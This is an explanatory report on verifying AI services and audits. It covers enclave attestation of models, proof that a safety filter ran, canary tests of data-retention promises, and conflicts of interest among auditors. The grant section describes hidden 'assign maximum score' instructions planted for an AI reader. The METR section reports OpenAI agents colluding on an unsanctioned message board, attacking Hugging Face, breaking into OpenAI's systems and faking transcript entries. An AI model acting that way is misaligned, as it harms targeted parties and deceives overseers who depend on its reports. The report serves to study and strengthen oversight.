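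Keeping the records slowed Llama-3.1-8B by 4 to 14% and Qwen3-14B by 7 to 15%, depending on block size. Each request needed 0.8 to 3.8 MB of storage, and each check took 6 to 27 seconds. At those rates, one machine could do 300 checks in between 30 minutes and 2 hours 15 minutes. The measurements appear to cover one pass through the model per request, but a discharge summary needs a pass for every token, so its records would be larger.

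Rounding is a more serious problem. The enclave's processor and the host's GPU never get exactly the same numbers, so the check has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest host could hide changes within that tolerance. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, changes large enough to alter a model's output were often no bigger than ordinary rounding errors. A host would struggle to calculate such changes while a customer waited, but *Trusting What You Cannot See* still recommends 32-bit numbers as the minimum for checking answers. These cut the errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 but take twice the memory. Because the tests used bfloat16 unless otherwise stated, the published slowdowns probably leave out most of the overhead of using 32-bit numbers.

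The hospital would also have to let the host keep the saved numbers until the audit. They come from patients' notes, and someone with the weights might be able to reconstruct part of the text from them. A host that had promised to delete everything after each request couldn't offer this kind of check without breaking that promise.

### Attaching evidence to every answer

If the host cooperates fully, the hospital can get evidence with each summary instead of relying on sampling. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs the model in an Intel TDX enclave with a confidential NVIDIA H100 GPU and signs a record of each answer. The record contains hashes of the question, weights, tokenizer and answer, along with the GPU's attestation. The tokenizer turns text into the numbers the model reads, so a host that altered it could change the answers without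 touching the weights.

PAL\*M can produce a similar record for a test, with hashes of the weights, the tokenizer, the test questions and the score. If the hashes of the weights and tokenizer in the auditor's test record match those in the record for a patient's summary, the hospital knows that the tested model wrote the summary. The hospital still has to check that the approved software includes the right system prompt, filters and generation settings, because the record for an answer has no separate entries for these.

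Signing is quick, but hashing the weights is slow. Chantasantitam and colleagues measured both a single answer and a session of 50 prompts, and compared them with the same enclave without PAL\*M's records:

| Model | One answer, without and with the record | 50 prompts, without and with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s and 43.3 s | 227 s and 256 s |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.1 s and 40.6 s | 471 s and 490 s |
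| Phi-4-Mini | 13.4 s and 29.9 s | 233 s and 249 s |

Producing the record made a single Llama answer take about three times as long, an increase of 198% over the ordinary time. The paper reports a 66% overhead because it divides the extra time by the longer total. Measuring the inputs and outputs, chiefly the 15 GB of weights, took about 27 of the 29 extra seconds. Over 50 prompts, the system does this measuring only once, so the increase falls to between 4 and 13%. A host that keeps one model loaded all day could spread the measuring time over many more answers.

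Chantasantitam and colleagues also used Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, to prove that an attacker who controls the host's ordinary software can't forge or replay a record. The proof assumes the chips are sound and excludes side channels and physical attacks, such as the theft of attestation keys.

Many hosts have no confidential GPUs. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriAttn, a system in which an ordinary GPU does the heavy arithmetic and an enclave on the central processor checks it. Earlier systems checked matrix multiplications with a shortcut called Freivalds' test, but kept returning to the enclave for the other steps. VeriAttn moves those steps to the GPU as well and checks them afterwards. On models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, it produced the first token of an answer to a 6,000-token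 prompt 2.6 to 3.4 times faster than the earlier approach, and generated each token of a 10,000-token answer 3.9 to 5.4 times faster. Those comparisons are with another enclave method, so they don't show how much slower VeriAttn is than ordinary serving. VeriAttn also doesn't keep data secret from the GPU's owner, so it could suit a company summarising public documents but probably not a hospital.

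### Evidence that a safety filter ran

Sometimes a customer cares more about the filter around a model than about the model itself. Suppose a small firm offers the hospital's patients a chatbot and says that a well-known filter screens every reply. The filter adds delay and cost, so the firm might quietly turn it off. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for the firm to show that the filter is still on.

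The firm puts an open-source filter and a small controlling program into an enclave, which measures both. The firm then loads its own chatbot, whose instructions can stay secret. Every message to and from the chatbot passes through the controlling program, which applies the filter and has the enclave sign a hash of the question and the reply. A patient's phone can compare the measurement with the public code. Jin and colleagues simulated a firm that altered the filter, the attestation or the reply, and the check caught all 210 attempts.

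The researchers tested the system on chatbots built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, in an Amazon enclave. In one test, generating a reply took 2.83 seconds in the enclave and 2.05 seconds outside it, while screening the reply took 0.55 seconds and 0.42 seconds. Across all their measurements, the enclave added 25 to 38% to the time, and each signed statement added about 0.1 seconds. Patients would hardly notice the delay, but the firm would have to rent a machine that cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the smallest ordinary machine that could run the chatbot.

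A filter that ran may still have let something dangerous through. In the same experiments, Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. The signed statement would have been valid for every message the filter missed. A dishonest firm can also practise on its own copy of the public filter until it finds wording that passes. If the firm's chatbot can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the filter, so Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the secret part to written instructions.

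The trial by Jin and colleagues shows how easily the problem of substitution returns. Llama Guard ran outside the enclave, and the controlling program called both it, through OpenRouter, and GPT-5.1, which wrote the replies, over the internet. The signed statement proved that the program had requested Llama Guard, but not that Llama Guard had produced the verdicts. Jin and colleagues leave each user to decide whether to trust those outside services. A stricter customer would require the filter model to run in an enclave too and to sign its verdicts.

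### Applicants who never chose the model

The hospital can change suppliers if the evidence doesn't satisfy it, but a scientist whose grant application goes to a government agency's AI has no such choice. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* adapts attestation to this situation. Before the competition opens, the agency signs a list of hashes covering the model, scoring rubric, prompt and software, and publishes it in a transparency log. This commits the agency to one configuration without revealing its contents.

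When an application arrives, the agency's software hashes the original file and extracts the visible text, because applicants might hide instructions such as "assign maximum score" in white letters or in the file's metadata. The software reports any suspicious content it removes. An enclave then scores the text and signs a timestamped bundle containing hashes of the original file, the extracted text and the full prompt, the measurement of the approved configuration, and the scores with their justifications. A rejected applicant can ask an appeal board to compare the bundle with the published list. The board can confirm that the agency used the declared model and rubric on the right file and didn't alter the scores afterwards. Human reviewers still make the funding decision.

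The extraction happens outside the enclave, so the agency could lose a paragraph by accident or on purpose. The board could detect this only by repeating the extraction and comparing hashes. If the agency alone controlled the published list, it could also change the list during the competition, so the design recommends that an independent body keep it. The design doesn't address repeated scoring. A language model can give the same application different scores on different runs, and the bundle reaches the public log only after the score exists. An official who disliked an applicant could therefore run the model several times and log only the lowest score. Logging the start of every run, as in a preregistered test, would expose the extra runs.

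The design has no prototype or measurements yet, and its guarantee is limited even in theory. If the rubric favours famous universities, attestation proves only that the agency applied the same bias to everyone. That would still help applicants, who could focus an appeal on the rubric and the judgment without first having to establish what the agency ran. Patients whose hospital uses AI are in much the same position and could use signed records similarly if a summary harmed them.

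### What customers can buy

As of December 2026, customers of the largest AI services generally can't get an attestation that identifies which model produced an answer. The September survey *Beyond Training*, which relied on documents saved on 22 May, found no enclave-based inference in the standard services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. It attributes the gap to the companies' product decisions, since the hardware is already on sale. It rates hardware-backed certificates for individual outputs less favourably, placing them roughly five to ten years away. That estimate looks too cautious for the basic technique, because PAL\*M had already produced such records on commercial chips in January. However, PAL\*M is a prototype for models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, which is far from a service with millions of users.

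The survey left out Microsoft's Azure on the grounds that its OpenAI service is essentially OpenAI's product with Microsoft's controls around it. But Azure has had a relevant service of its own, called confidential inferencing. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable*, it runs a language model in an enclave and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. That covers most of what the hospital needs to check, if the service offers the model the hospital wants.

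Developments since May include OpenAI's reported tests of private inference and Cohere's encrypted Model Vault. Smaller companies such as Tinfoil, Phala and NEAR AI already sell inference in enclaves. They market it mainly for privacy, though, and the audit of six enclave-based systems found that a valid attestation doesn't always identify the model.

A hospital that insists on proof today should therefore choose a model with public weights and a service whose attestation covers the hash of those weights, so that the auditor can test a copy with the same hash. It could instead rent a machine with a confidential GPU and run the model itself. If it needs a model whose weights a large developer keeps secret, it has to rely on a dated model name, a contract that requires notice of changes, and its own secret test prompts, repeated weekly.

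## Checking a provider's promises about customer data

Even when the hospital can establish which model wrote a summary, it must usually rely on the host's account of what happened to the patient's notes afterwards. Many providers promise zero data retention (ZDR), meaning that they do not routinely store prompts and answers after processing a request. Between July and November 2026, HD Moore and a team at Dragos, a US security company, tested such promises from outside. They sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services, put unique false secrets in each one, and watched for attempts to use them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports break-ins at three providers, stolen prompts and ignored ZDR settings.

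### How a planted key identifies the prompt that leaked

Security researchers call such bait canary credentials. Moore's included keys to Amazon's cloud service (AWS), server passwords, web links and references to private code repositories. The AWS keys worked, but the accounts behind them were empty. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moore put each item in a single prompt to a single provider and controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use it.

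Suppose the team puts one key in a single request marked ZDR and sends the request to provider A on 3 October. If someone logs in to AWS with that key on 5 October, the team can match the key to the request in its records and know that somebody obtained the request or a copy of it. The keys are too long and random to guess.

The key identifies the prompt and the company that first received it, but that company may have forwarded the request to another. Faisal's claim that any use would reveal exactly which link in the chain had leaked is therefore a little too strong. Researchers can narrow down the source by comparing routes. If secrets leak whenever a request reaches one developer's model, whichever reseller handled it, the developer is the likely source. How a secret is used also helps. A program that scans links for malware may open a web address without anyone reading the prompt, but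 it would be unlikely to log in with somebody's key and create new users.

### Intruders, resellers and a link scanner

*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the earliest break-in dated from mid-July and that none of the three breached providers knew about the intruders until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys, and the attackers tried some of them within hours. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems, so Dragos concluded that the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

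Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that the stolen material included requests the provider had rejected before any model ran. The attacker must therefore have been copying requests as they entered the system. Such an attacker could steal every prompt even if the provider deleted them all on schedule. At the other two breached providers, the attackers stole requests marked for zero data retention (ZDR).

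Some prompts leaked without a break-in. On one resale market for AI services, the seller with the lowest price receives the customer's request. Individual sellers offered models cheaply, switched on logging and read what arrived. Dragos saw people on home internet connections open the secret links in a browser and type the planted passwords into its servers by hand. Another routing service sent part of its traffic to this market without telling its customers, so they could not avoid those sellers.

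The third kind of leak came from a Chinese AI laboratory, whose system opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. It did so for about two-thirds of the requests marked ZDR or "no data collection", even when they came through American resellers. One link appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after the request, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Automatic scanning can't fully explain this, although the staff may have been discussing a security alert. A large American provider also opened a planted link, more than two months after a single request to its search service.

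Several companies have since disclosed incidents of their own, and a promise to delete would have helped in only some of them.

| Company | What happened | Would deleting every request after answering it have prevented this? |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent published an access token by mistake, and someone used it to download stored samples of prompts | Yes |
| Fireworks AI | Intruders took stored transcripts of chats with Notion's AI | Yes |
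| MiniMax | A security system saved links from prompts and opened some of them | Only partly, since a scanner can open a link before deleting it |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests to MiniMax's own service, where others may have read or stored them | Only if MiniMax deleted them too |
| Phala | An intruder read requests while a server was processing them | No |

Dragos named none of the three breached providers in its report, so the table may not describe the same break-ins.

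### What Notion learned about Fireworks

Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, sent some of its customers' AI chats to Fireworks AI, a company that runs open models for others. It used Fireworks partly to classify chats for a feature that shows customers how they use AI. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks reported on 2 November that intruders had reached a small set of data, which turned out to be Notion's artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next day and deleted its data from Fireworks on 4 November. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruders might have customers' data as well, and on 8 November it confirmed that they had a dataset containing chat transcripts.

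The incident affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and most of the transcripts from those workspaces had no label showing who wrote them. But Fireworks had promised in its contract to keep no data. *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Notion's help page as saying that during the investigation "we learned that data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". The intruders had reached Fireworks' machines on 24 October, so Notion's deletion came 11 days too late. Notion discovered the broken promise only because someone stole the data, and might otherwise never have found out.

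### How OpenRouter and MiniMax responded

On 22 November OpenRouter removed three of the providers it passes requests to and withdrew zero-data-retention (ZDR) status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for a particular model). Some of these withdrawals were precautionary, so 125 is not a count of endpoints that broke their promises. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method for regular use and checking whether providers forward requests to other companies. Endpoints must pass validation to regain ZDR status. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems and notified every customer who might be affected. By 1 December it hadn't named the three providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

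Customers therefore have to find out for themselves whether their supplier was one of them. *MiniMax data exposure warning* (The News International, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos identified the Chinese AI developer MiniMax as a company whose systems had exposed data that customers had instructed it not to retain.

MiniMax gave a narrower account on 24 November. As the Chinese-language digest *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) summarises it, a security monitoring system copied web links from some forwarded requests into a security log and automatically visited some of the links. The affected requests included some that OpenRouter had identified as ZDR. MiniMax switched the system off on the forwarding routes it had identified and deleted the saved links. It found no other disclosure to outsiders of prompts or answers in the requests it examined.

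Saving only the links can still do harm. Anyone with a link to a shared scan may be able to view the scan, and opening a single-use link can stop the intended reader from using it. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told users of three of those models to treat any confidential information they had sent as exposed.

The hospital can reduce its risk by buying directly from the company that runs the model, because a ZDR setting binds only the first company to receive the request. If it uses OpenRouter, it can restrict its requests to ZDR endpoints. Opting out of training is much weaker, since it excludes providers that train on customers' data but not those that store it. The hospital can also plant canaries, for example by giving an invented patient a web link that nobody else has.

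### Why silence proves little

A planted secret raises an alarm only if someone obtains it and then uses it. Suppose an intruder copies a fraction *p* of the hospital's requests and tries a fraction *q* of the secrets in them. If each secret's fate is independent of the others, the chance that *n* planted secrets all stay silent is

(1 − *pq*)ⁿ

With 100 planted secrets, an intruder who copies one request in 50 and tries half the secrets in those copies would escape notice about 37% of the time. With 500, that chance falls below 1%. But if a provider stores every request and never uses the secrets, *q* is zero and the provider will always escape notice, however many secrets the hospital plants. The same is true of a thief who wants only medical histories, not passwords.

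Canaries are therefore good at exposing greedy or careless people, and Dragos's results show there were many. But canaries can't confirm that a provider deletes anything, and a provider could train a model on the notes without opening a link or trying a key. To get evidence of compliance, the hospital needs a system that gives the provider little opportunity to keep the notes.

### Apple's and Google's private clouds

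Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac to handle alone. The device first checks that the servers' attested software appears in a public transparency log, then encrypts each request so that only those servers can read it. Apple designed the servers to delete the request after answering it, and left out the remote-login tools that an administrator could use to look inside. An outside company relays the traffic and hides the user's internet address, which makes it hard for an attacker to steer a particular person's requests to a compromised server.

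Apple also publishes the server software, the source code for some security-critical parts, and a tool that lets researchers run the software on their own Macs. Outsiders can search the software for code that keeps data and check that the software matches the log. This is more than most providers allow, but Apple makes the chips, runs the service and writes the phone software that does the checking, so customers get much less protection against Apple itself.

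Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, works similarly for Gemini models, with enclaves on Google's own TPU chips and relays that hide users' IP addresses. At launch, outsiders had to rely mainly on Google's description of the design and a review that Google had commissioned from the security firm NCC Group. NCC Group found some flaws in the attestation code and a timing leak that it considered low-risk. It concluded that Google had strongly limited the exposure of users' data unless Google as an organisation decided otherwise, an exception that matters to customers who want proof that Google itself will keep its promise.

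### Proving that a program cannot keep the notes

Kang's team has built two prototypes, together called Confine, that replace some code review with mathematical proofs. The first, Verity, runs Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. Its proof shows that a successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it returns through the encrypted channel of the customer who asked. This needs proving because a language model saves intermediate results in memory while it writes. If Alice sends her medical record and Bob then uses the same server, a faulty program could reuse some of Alice's results when it answers Bob. Every memory access could be technically valid, so ordinary checks for memory errors would find nothing wrong.

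Bastion, the second prototype, uses an existing program, llama2.c, without modifying it. The proof shows that the compiled program can't create, change or delete files, and can write its output only to one designated private channel. The proof holds for any weights in the supported Llama-2-7B layout, so changing the weights doesn't require a new one. Bastion doesn't cover whatever reads the other end of that channel, so that has to be checked separately.

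An outsider can examine the public code and proofs, then use attestation to confirm that a server loaded the program they describe. This gives stronger assurance than an auditor's opinion about the code, but it still depends on the hardware being sound. The proved programs are also far simpler than commercial ones. SGLang, through which an intruder entered NEAR AI's servers, handles many customers' requests across several GPUs and constantly gains new features. Each change to proved software may require changes to its proof.

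### Misuse that no single request reveals

MiniMax's scanner was a security measure, and a provider has legitimate reasons to watch for customers who use its models to plan attacks. Under ZDR, the provider can check each request as it arrives but can't compare it with last week's requests. Someone could split a dangerous project into 20 harmless-looking questions, and a filter that checks them one at a time might pass them all.

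Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning something harmful, and such users are twice as likely as others to ask a certain kind of ambiguous question. After one such question, the chance that the user is dangerous is about 1 in 50,000. After 20, if each counts as independent evidence, the odds have risen by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, to roughly ten to one that the user is dangerous. A provider that deleted the first 19 questions would see only the twentieth and would still put the chance at about 1 in 50,000.

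The example assumes the questions are independent, which is generous, because a chemistry student may ask many ambiguous questions for the same innocent reason. But it still shows why developers tend to reserve ZDR for companies they already trust. A hospital can probably get it, while a small firm with equally sensitive data may not. Full retention solves the developer's problem, but a system that searches conversations for weapons plans could just as easily search them for political opinions, and the customer can't see its instructions.

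### Encrypted logs that only an agreed program can read

The creators of the auditor-in-a-box prototype propose a compromise that they call ZDR-lite. The provider keeps the conversations but can't read them:

1. The customer and the provider sign a plan, as in an audit of private files, that fixes which questions the provider may ask and what form the answers take.
2. An enclave creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one with its attestation. Only the same software on the same chip can recover the private key.
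3. The provider encrypts each conversation with the public key and stores only the encrypted version.
4. When the provider wants to look for misuse, it sends the encrypted logs and its question to the enclave. The enclave refuses any question outside the plan, and otherwise releases only the agreed answer.

In the prototype's worked example, a user uploads a batch of chats, and the provider may ask only what percentage of them are about work. The enclave withholds the text and releases only totals, for groups of at least three. To detect misuse, a provider might instead ask whether any account has gathered most of the steps for making a particular weapon.

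This lets the provider draw on past conversations again, but the customer no longer has zero retention. If an attacker breaks the enclave or steals its private key, years of conversations may become readable at once, which could not happen if the provider had really deleted them. The provider's ordinary servers also handle each request unencrypted, so the customer must still trust the provider not to keep a copy. Running the model inside an enclave as well would mostly remove that weakness, but it would cost more.

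If the private key is tied to one program and one chip, the logs become unreadable when the chip fails. Fixing a bug also changes the software's measurement, so the new version can't recover the key. The engineers could let approved updates receive the key, but then whoever approves updates could approve one that reveals the logs. The customer would need a veto, or at least time to inspect each update before it took effect.

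Short answers protect customers but limit what the provider can do about misuse. A single "yes" isn't enough to identify which of a million accounts to suspend, because that takes about 20 bits. Releasing the account's name would be more useful but also more harmful to a customer the model had wrongly flagged. Totals can also leak information if the provider can choose the batches. It could request totals for ten conversations and then for the same ten plus one more. The difference would reveal the added conversation's category, even though both batches are well above the minimum of three.

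Because the logs record what users write, a user planning an attack could fill them with false context, such as references to a licensed laboratory, or with hidden instructions to the model that will later search them. The user could also open accounts with several providers and ask each one a few of the 20 questions. No provider's enclave would then hold enough of the questions to reveal the pattern unless the providers pooled their encrypted logs, which would give a thief a single, much larger target.

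## Who chooses, pays and hosts the auditor, and who may publish

A developer can accept every technical check described so far and still get the verdict it wants by hiring an auditor who hopes for more work, limiting the audit to a few safe questions, and keeping the right to remove parts of the report. Every signature on the evidence would still be valid. Many of an audit's decisions are made before an enclave starts or after it shuts down, often by someone with a stake in the result.

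| Decision | Conflict | Rule that would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | The developer can look for a lenient one | An outside body assigns an auditor from a list of qualified ones |
| Who pays | The auditor fears losing the next contract | A common fund pays a fixed fee |
| Who sets the scope | The developer can leave out the questions it fears | The auditor can add questions, and the report lists any the developer refused |
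| Who grants access | The developer can supply favourable records, or reward friendly auditors | A standard contract sets the minimum, and an unexplained refusal counts against the developer |
| Who hosts the test | The host can watch the test or switch it off | A third party hosts it, and a public log records every start |
| Who approves publication | The developer can remove embarrassing findings | The developer can remove only agreed kinds of secret, and an arbitrator settles disputes |
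| Who acts on failure | A bad report may cost the developer nothing | A regulator or customer names the consequence in advance |

In AI, the developer has a say in most of these decisions. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers negotiate the terms of outside assessments privately, one contract at a time, and sometimes don't reveal who the assessors are. Developers take part voluntarily, so an assessor who wants to see the next model has to stay on good terms with the developer. One company can also fill several roles, as Google did in the Gemini pilot. Trask and colleagues say that evaluators who obtain a leading model's weights usually have a close relationship with its developer, for example as its employees.

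### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how these arrangements affect auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. In 1996 the state's High Court required plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit by an outside firm, which each plant chose and paid. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. Even so, a plant could reportedly buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements.

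Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. By random choice, 233 plants moved to the new system and 240 stayed with the old one. The new system ran for two years and had four parts:

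1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

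Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. These auditors had reported 93% of plants within the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where they would show compliance without attracting attention.

| | Old system | New system |
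|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat dust readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as legal, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made the largest cuts.

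Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest firms, because a firm that had falsified readings for paying clients could measure properly when somebody else chose it, paid it and checked its work.

The trial can't show how much each part contributed, because the plants got all four together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay achieves little without checks, because a plant can still offer a bribe. Checks are weak if plants choose their auditors, because auditors known to be lenient still win business. And random assignment at the old price would leave auditors without enough money to take the readings. Non-randomised evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy improved results further in the second year.

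Finance has a similar problem. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

### How far the trial applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other industries or countries. The basic conflict is the same in AI, because an auditor has a reason to please the client that chose and pays it. But it is much harder to infer the size of the effect in AI from their results.

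One difference between auditing plants in Gujarat and auditing AI is the number of audits. A team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year. If each false report had an independent one-in-five chance of a repeat check, a team that falsified all 15 would escape detection only about 4% of the time. An AI auditor that had three clients a year and falsified all three reports would escape 51% of the time. To deter that auditor equally well, someone would have to repeat about two-thirds of its audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a basic audit of a leading AI system costs $300,000 to $600,000, so the repeats would add an average of $200,000 to $400,000 per audit.

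Repeating only the test would cost far less. If the auditor's signed record contains hashes of the model, the questions and the harness, a second auditor can run the same test on the same weights in another enclave. A saved model stays the same, so the second auditor wouldn't need to hurry, whereas the checker in Gujarat had to arrive before the plant's emissions changed. The second auditor would still have to allow for chance differences between runs, and couldn't repeat an interview or a judgment about acceptable risk as mechanically as a dust reading.

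The plants knew when the auditor was coming, so they could turn on their filters for the day. Models that recognise tests create a similar problem. The colleges' unannounced visits made it harder for plants to prepare. The closest equivalent for AI is to hide test prompts among a customer's ordinary requests.

Penalties also matter. In the year before the trial, Gujarat's regulator cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants that later submitted audits, so plants had reason to fear an accurate report. A truthful AI audit might change little if the developer could ignore it and keep selling the model.

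The plants in the trial were also very different clients from AI developers. Each had reported less than about $2 million in capital investment. A leading AI developer is much richer than any of its auditors and controls things they want besides money, including early access to models, computing time and future jobs. Paying auditors from a common fund would remove only the influence that comes from paying their fees.

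### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A developer can also gain influence by paying for the test itself. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult, previously unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI had funded it, but Epoch disclosed this only on 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

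OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and their solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material it could access. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch's staff later said that the contract had restricted what they could say, and that they should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

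Nobody produced evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. The gap between that score and the announced 25% shows why readers needed to know about the funding and the access before they judged the 25%. It doesn't show that the first score was dishonest, because the released model wasn't the one in the announcement and OpenAI had used more computing power in its own test.

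A developer can pay for a useful test that nobody else would fund. This is safer if Epoch, or whoever writes the questions, names the funder from the start and keeps the questions hidden from the developer, for example by running the test in an enclave.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

An auditor can have a conflict of interest even when the provider pays it no fee. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an outside investigation of how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These findings embarrassed OpenAI, so the arrangement clearly allowed METR to publish some bad news.

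METR took no payment for the work, but OpenAI gave it the $400,000 worth of AI services it used. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues give for an entire basic audit. OpenAI also controlled how fast METR could use the models.

Six of the seven agreed questions closely resembled ones METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned fixes would be enough. It also excluded a later incident in which agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations, which could take weeks or months, to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess the developer's remedies. A narrow first inquiry can get basic facts out sooner,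 but a hospital deciding whether to keep using the models would need answers to several of the excluded questions.

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the work in six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI selected the records they read. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out gaps in its draft reports, and OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which were already in the first set.

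METR then checked for missing transcripts by picking 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other auditors could use this method instead of taking the company's word that a collection is complete. However, the message-board records also came from OpenAI, so the check compared one set of the company's data with another.

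The agents had also faked entries in at least 7% of the transcripts, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. METR found only small experiments of this kind, but it couldn't rule out a successful cover-up. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of METR's reading, was also one of the models that had taken part in the incident. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. An auditor in this position needs logs that the agents can't alter and, where possible, a model from a different developer to read them.

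OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private version quoted the agents' recorded reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations, and METR paraphrased some of the others. The two organisations agreed on how to describe the deletions, and METR kept the right to tell readers if OpenAI removed something important and refused to let METR describe it. According to the front page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

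This is a useful safeguard when outsiders can't see the deleted text, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment of what was important. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. It acknowledges that these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", though it stands by its findings. This admission is good evidence that an auditor can feel pressure from a company that pays it nothing, because the company can refuse access next time.

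If a law or contract guaranteed access after a serious incident, METR wouldn't have to worry about being invited back. Brundage and colleagues would also let an arbitrator settle disputes about redaction. They would give the company a chance to correct factual errors and would record its objections, so readers could see what it had tried to change.

### The dispute over talking to METR

An auditor also depends on employees who will answer its questions. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

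Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives both accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details of what the three had done.

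Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

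In that letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they had followed the company's working norms at the time, and they deny being the source of a leak to the press. They argue that their former colleagues can't know what is allowed if conduct that was normal last month is now a reason for dismissal. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they also feared OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment, and that OpenAI said it had not abandoned the commitment.

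These accounts don't establish why OpenAI fired them. Korbak's role in the investigation doesn't prove that the company was punishing him for it, and an employee authorised to speak to an auditor can still share something improper. OpenAI says its policies are clear, but outsiders will find that hard to assess without knowing which policies it meant or what information was involved.

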